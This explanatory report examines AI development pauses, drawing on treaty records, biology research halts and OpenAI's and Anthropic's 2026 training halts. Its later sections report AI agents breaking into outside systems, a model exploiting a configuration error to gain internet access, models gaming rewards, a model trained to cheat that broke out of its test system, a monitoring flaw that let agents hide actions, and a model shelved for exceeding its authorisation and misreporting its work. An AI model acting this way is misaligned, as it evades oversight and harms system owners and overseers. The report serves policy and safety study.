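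People also disagree about how bad a permanent pause would be. For Bostrom it would mean giving up the chance of a 1,400-year life. Grace worries far more about too little regulation than too much, so she can accept a larger chance that a pause lasts too long.

### How other treaties have ended

Lennart Finke, in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, studied the provisions for ending eight treaty regimes. None of the treaties has specific criteria for ending the agreement once it has achieved its purpose. They mostly cover what happens when a country wants to leave early.

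| Agreement | Planned duration | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic arms reduction, US and Soviet Union, 1991 | 15 years, with extensions of five | Later treaties replaced it; the last of them has expired |
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | About 14 years | Ended after Japan gave notice |
| Nuclear non-proliferation, 1968 | 25 years at first | Still in force; North Korea announced that it was leaving |
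| Prohibition of nuclear weapons, 2017 | Unlimited | In force, but no nuclear power has signed |
| Anti-ballistic missiles, 1972 | Unlimited | Ended after the US withdrew in 2002 |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | Unlimited | In force; nobody has withdrawn, but some have cheated |
| Paris climate agreement, 2015 | Unlimited | In force; the US left, rejoined and gave notice again |
| Ozone layer, 1985 and 1987 | Unlimited | In force |

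This record only partly supports the fear that a pause would become permanent. The agreements that limited what the strongest military powers could build have all ended, including the missile treaty that had no end date. The broad bans have lasted longer, but they mostly forbid things that few countries wanted or could easily build. An AI pause led by the United States and China would be more like the first group, because both countries want the technology. On this evidence, such a pause seems more likely to end too early than to last forever, though eight cases are far too few to estimate the probability.

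### What should end an AI pause?

A good condition for lifting a pause would track the real danger, and all sides could tell when developers had met it. Finke finds that these aims conflict. A fixed date is easy to check but is unrelated to whether AI has become safe. Progress in safety research is much more relevant, but governments may disagree about whether there has been enough. He also wants conditions that give countries some freedom to withdraw, since otherwise they may refuse to sign or cheat.

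Governments could end the pause after a period without AI accidents. But developers might build dangerous systems once they could train again, even if systems were safe under the restrictions, and someone who wanted the pause to continue could cause an accident on purpose. A council of experts could instead judge the danger, though governments might weigh unemployment or military risks differently from the council.

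Technical tests can also mislead. In one that Finke describes, developers paid people to try to make an AI system produce harmful answers. In a combined 3,000 hours, no tester succeeded in all ten of the cases the developers had set. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded in all ten within five days. If governments had used the first result as their condition for lifting a pause, they would have lifted it too soon.

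Finke therefore proposes to settle the conditions later. The agreement would limit training compute for five years while a new organisation worked out conditions for raising the limit. Those conditions would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If the signatories could not agree after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A country could leave sooner in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is about the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre.

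Barnett worries that a pause would continue until someone proved that AI is safe, whereas under Finke's plan it would end unless the signatories agreed to extend it. The drawback is that one government could end the pause by refusing an extension, even if the danger had not fallen. Finke also recognises that developers who expected the agreement to expire would spend the last months preparing to speed up. He would raise the compute limit in steps. This would make a sudden rush less likely if the signatories had agreed on the conditions, but it would not help if the agreement ran out.

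The 2025 statement on superintelligence makes scientific consensus and public support the conditions for ending a delay. These are closer to the right conditions than a date is, but the statement doesn't specify who would decide whether they had been met. Finke suggests that governments could start by asking AI experts in the United States and China which dangers concern them and what evidence would reassure them. He expects contradictory answers at first. Researchers could ask these questions before any pause began.

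## What happened when research was paused before?

Nobody has tried an AI pause that lasts for years or binds every leading country. The closest precedents are two halts in biology, one organised by scientists and one by the American government, and a series of shorter halts at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026.

### Recombinant DNA, 1974–1975

In the early 1970s biologists learnt to combine DNA from different organisms into what is known as recombinant DNA, and to copy it in bacteria. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and he postponed the experiment.

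In July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists worldwide to put off experiments that would give bacteria new toxins, new resistance to antibiotics or genes from animal viruses. Nobody had fallen ill, and the signers acknowledged they had little data on the danger. Other work with recombinant DNA continued.

The halt lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the experiments could go ahead if the precautions matched the estimated risk. Riskier experiments would need sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and scientists would still not attempt the most dangerous ones. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biology, turned these ideas into rules for anyone who received its grants.

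Berg later wrote that everyone had observed the halt, although no law required it. The scientists gave up little by stopping. Few laboratories could do such experiments in 1974, they had nothing to sell yet, and most depended on public money. But in the same years the Soviet Union was setting up its secret biological weapons programme, which later used genetic engineering. The Asilomar organisers had left deliberate misuse off the agenda.

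Competition further strained the rules that followed the pause. By 1977 several teams were racing to copy the gene for insulin, a drug many diabetics need. A team at the University of California, San Francisco, used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. The researchers said they had misunderstood the rules, destroyed the material and repeated the work with a certified carrier.

Local politicians stopped some of this research too. In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for three months, and later extended the halt. It asked a panel of residents to study the question. The panel recommended a few extra precautions, and in February 1977 the council let the work go ahead. Public alarm did not make this pause permanent, perhaps because the council had given the panel the job of working out how to end it.

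It is still unclear whether the 1974 halt made anyone safer. No known outbreak has come from recombinant DNA, which could mean that the precautions worked or that the danger was never there. James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA and signed the letter calling for the halt, came to think it had been a false alarm. In the late 1970s, NIH scientists put genes from a mouse virus into bacteria in a high-security laboratory and exposed mice to them. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus, and by the early 1980s the NIH had dropped most of its restrictions.

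The halt gave scientists time to agree on precautions, but doing the experiment showed them how small this particular danger was. This fits Belrose's view that researchers have to work with what they are worried about, though here they agreed on precautions first.

### Gain-of-function research, 2014–2017

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new abilities. The disputed experiments make dangerous viruses spread more easily or cause worse disease, so that scientists can recognise natural strains that might start a pandemic. In 2011 teams in Rotterdam and Wisconsin altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets. The following January, 39 flu researchers agreed to stop such work for 60 days while governments and scientists discussed it, but the pause lasted a year.

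In 2014 American government laboratories made several serious mistakes. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax, and shipped a flu sample contaminated with H5N1. These accidents did not involve gain-of-function research, but they weakened confidence that laboratories could handle the riskiest viruses safely. In October the White House stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful in mammals, and asked researchers with other funding to stop voluntarily.

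The pause also stopped some work meant to protect people. Researchers complained, for example, that they could no longer develop animals for testing MERS treatments. The NIH had halted 21 projects and eventually let ten of them continue.

Meanwhile, the government commissioned a risk assessment of about a thousand pages, and its biosecurity advisers concluded in 2016 that only a small subset of the research was dangerous enough to need extra oversight. In December 2017, officials lifted the pause and set up a panel to review such projects before the government funded them.

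The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a leading critic of the experiments, called the review panel a small step forward. He thought the research had done almost nothing to prepare the world for a pandemic while risking an accidental one. The panel considered only proposals that funding agencies sent it, so by 2021 it had reviewed just three projects.

The pause applied only to American funding, and even there, what it covered depended on who interpreted its wording. In 2016 the NIH asked EcoHealth Alliance, an American nonprofit, whether the pause covered bat coronavirus experiments that EcoHealth was funding at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. EcoHealth argued that it did not, and the NIH agreed on the condition that the researchers report any altered virus that grew much faster than the original. In 2021 the NIH said EcoHealth had failed to report a worrying result promptly, which EcoHealth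 disputed. According to the NIH, the viruses in these experiments were too different from the Covid virus to have been its source.

The argument outlasted the pause. In May 2025 President Trump ordered another halt to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research.

### OpenAI's halts in 2026

After its agents broke into outside systems in July, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters, then gradually allowed this again under stricter controls. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well. The pause covered the latest models intended for release, and the company held back its largest planned run for longer. Smaller training runs, other research and product work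 continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

OpenAI was also responding to early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this could be the first time a frontier lab had committed to slowing one of its own models over such concerns.

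OpenAI used the pause to isolate its training systems and monitor them more closely. Staff are now expected to stop an activity if a monitor detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary and they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power that monitored work needs. With a fixed number of chips, OpenAI can therefore do about a sixth less of this work, even after the pause ends.

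OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August but still held back some smaller experiments, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Less than a month later, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again, this time for 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

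OpenAI cut off internet access and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed before it resumed training on 1 October. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that it announced the restart three weeks later. A company can evidently fix specific weaknesses during a short pause. But OpenAI had also paused in August to secure its training systems, and a model got out again the following month.

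Outside reviewers could check only part of this work. METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, had found several more weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

In late September OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, saying the model was not good enough at staying within its authorisation or at telling users what kind of work it had done. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported the arrival of a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. The next day, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI described both its training pauses and its shelving of the model as ways of pacing development. If shelving the model was a form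 of pacing, it was brief, because OpenAI was selling a successor within two months.

### Anthropic's halts in 2026

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes two times the company interrupted its work before the summer's break-ins. In February it discarded three days of training on a model that had learnt to game its reward, and resumed from an earlier version. In April it froze changes for about a month to its training environments, the simulated tasks in which a model practises. Staff found problems in more than 10% of the environments and put those back only after fixing them.

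Anthropic found that its own models had also broken into outside systems during tests. It then stopped outside organisations from running cyber evaluations on unreleased models, briefly stopped running its own, and paused training in higher-risk environments for several weeks. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) notes that the company had previously said it would not need to pause if people followed its guardrails.

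By 31 August outside evaluations had resumed under new rules, including sealed test systems and continuous monitoring. Most of the training had resumed too, but some high-risk environments still needed a manual review or a better monitor. Pausing evaluations creates a safety risk of its own, because outsiders can't look for dangers in an unreleased model during the pause.

Anthropic's best evidence that the repairs were worth the time is an experiment in which it deliberately trained a model in 80 environments where cheating was possible. In simulations, that model tended to break out of its test system and attack other computers. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved as much. Cleaning up training environments therefore probably makes models safer. But the clean-up in April did not prevent the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in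 July, and the company suspects that flaws it missed may have contributed to them.

In October Anthropic took its models off the live internet for all internal agent evaluations. It will keep the restriction until it is confident it can control and track them, according to UA.News' *Anthropic cuts off internet access for internal AI agent tests*.

The largest delay was to pretraining, the first stage of building a model. When Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, it told investors that it had put off pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month to guard against theft, as reported in NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. On 30 November, Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, which would last at least six weeks, from November to January, and would also give the company time to improve the model's alignment (quoted in StanislavKrym,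 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

Smaller-scale research continues during the delay, which Anthropic has said it will extend if its security is not good enough by January, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Dozens of engineers have moved from making models more capable to working on safety and security, and more than 100 other employees are following.

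A critic writing in techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. The critic still believes the company moved something, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk. Anthropic also kept releasing products, including two new models on 9 November.

| Pause | Trigger | Length | What carried on | Position in December 2026 |
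|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some recombinant DNA experiments, 1974 | Scientists' concern | 7 months | Other recombinant DNA work | Ended at Asilomar; rules followed |
| Bird flu transmission experiments, 2012 | Two studies on ferrets | 60 days planned, a year in practice | Other flu research | Researchers ended it |
| Gain-of-function funding, 2014 | Laboratory accidents | 3 years 2 months | Exempted projects; work with other funding | Replaced by reviews; new halt ordered in 2025 |
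| OpenAI, August 2026 | July break-ins; Astra's hacking ability | 2 weeks, longer for the largest run | Smaller runs, other research, products | Large run restarted on 28 August |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Model gained internet access | 11 days | Existing products | Training resumed offline |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in staying within limits | Never released | Work on a successor | Replaced by GPT-6.2 |
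| Anthropic, outside cyber evaluations | Unauthorised access during tests | About a month or less | Other testing | Resumed under new rules |
| Anthropic, risky training environments | Unauthorised access during tests | Several weeks for most | Other training | Mostly resumed by the end of August |
| Anthropic, pretraining | Decision to raise its own standards | At least 6 weeks | Smaller research, products | Due to start in January |

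### Promises that depend on rivals

AI companies made promises about pausing long before they paused anything. In September 2023, Anthropic promised in its first Responsible Scaling Policy to stop training more powerful models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. The promise did not depend on what other companies did.

That changed in stages. The October 2024 version of the policy allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor reached a dangerous level without equivalent ones, because Anthropic's own models would then add little to the total risk. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the general promise to pause, arguing that the world could become less safe if one company stopped to make its systems safer while others went ahead without strong protections. The new policy, as quoted in *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm*, requires Anthropic to "delay AI development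 and deployment as needed" when it is ahead. The delay ends once the company has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or once it no longer has a lead.

OpenAI added a similar clause to its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. Under the clause, OpenAI might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the danger had really changed and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change and keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's.

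If several companies have clauses like these, one careless release could give all the others a reason to relax. OpenAI's conditions limit this effect, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, it also said that it increasingly makes safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards.

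Anthropic and OpenAI both slowed down even though their rivals kept working at full speed. Anthropic paused several times in the same year it dropped its promise, and OpenAI stopped in August rather than cite its 2025 clause to keep going. These delays were short enough to fit within a lead of a few months, so they don't show what either company would do if safety required a year's delay.

Anthropic and OpenAI released models during each other's pauses. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into OpenAI's second halt, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 while Anthropic was holding back its pretraining. They had not agreed to take turns. Both had also paused some training after the July break-ins, each to deal with its own incidents.

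OpenAI says the September halt came "at a real competitive cost". Anthropic warned investors that pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors. Earlier in 2026, it held back its Mythos model for four months, and Amodei wrote that it had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". These are the companies' own estimates, and both want governments to restrict their competitors, so they have a reason to emphasize the competitive harm.

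There is little outside evidence of how much pausing hurt the companies. OpenAI claimed that GPT-6.2 beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work. That suggests OpenAI's halts had not left it far behind, though it is only one test. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning its delay made headlines, but index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

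Both companies say shared rules would solve the problem. OpenAI has started publishing its results on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a possible basis for common thresholds. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, Anthropic wants a lawful way for the industry to coordinate and verify its pace, and in the meantime will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to make future models more capable. Research on safety, alignment and security is exempt from the wait, but Anthropic decides which projects count.

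### Did progress jump, or did the pauses drag on?

The company pauses were too short to create much of an overhang. If a company's computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, it grows by about 4% in two weeks and 11% in six. The companies also kept using many of their chips for other work. If OpenAI or Anthropic speeds up in 2027, the extra computing power from these pauses will explain very little of it.

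Genetic engineering advanced quickly after Asilomar, and by 1978 scientists had made human insulin in bacteria. But the technique was only a few years old, and most work with it had never stopped, so rapid progress was likely anyway. Gain-of-function research is also a poor guide, because AI depends on equipment that becomes much cheaper every year and gain-of-function research does not.

The flu researchers planned to pause for 60 days but stopped for a year, and when the American government controlled the restart, scientists waited more than three years. OpenAI's training halts ended within weeks because OpenAI set the conditions for restarting and judged when it had met them. Waiting for governments to write rules can make a pause much longer, but a company that judges its own work can restart too soon. None of these pauses became permanent, and none stopped a whole field.

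Some critics doubt that pauses of a few weeks can deal with the main danger. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which would probably require an agreement with China. Most of the repairs of 2026 dealt with faults that engineers could find and fix in existing systems, which gives his argument some support. Nobody has shown that a few more weeks would be enough to align a system much more capable than its developers.
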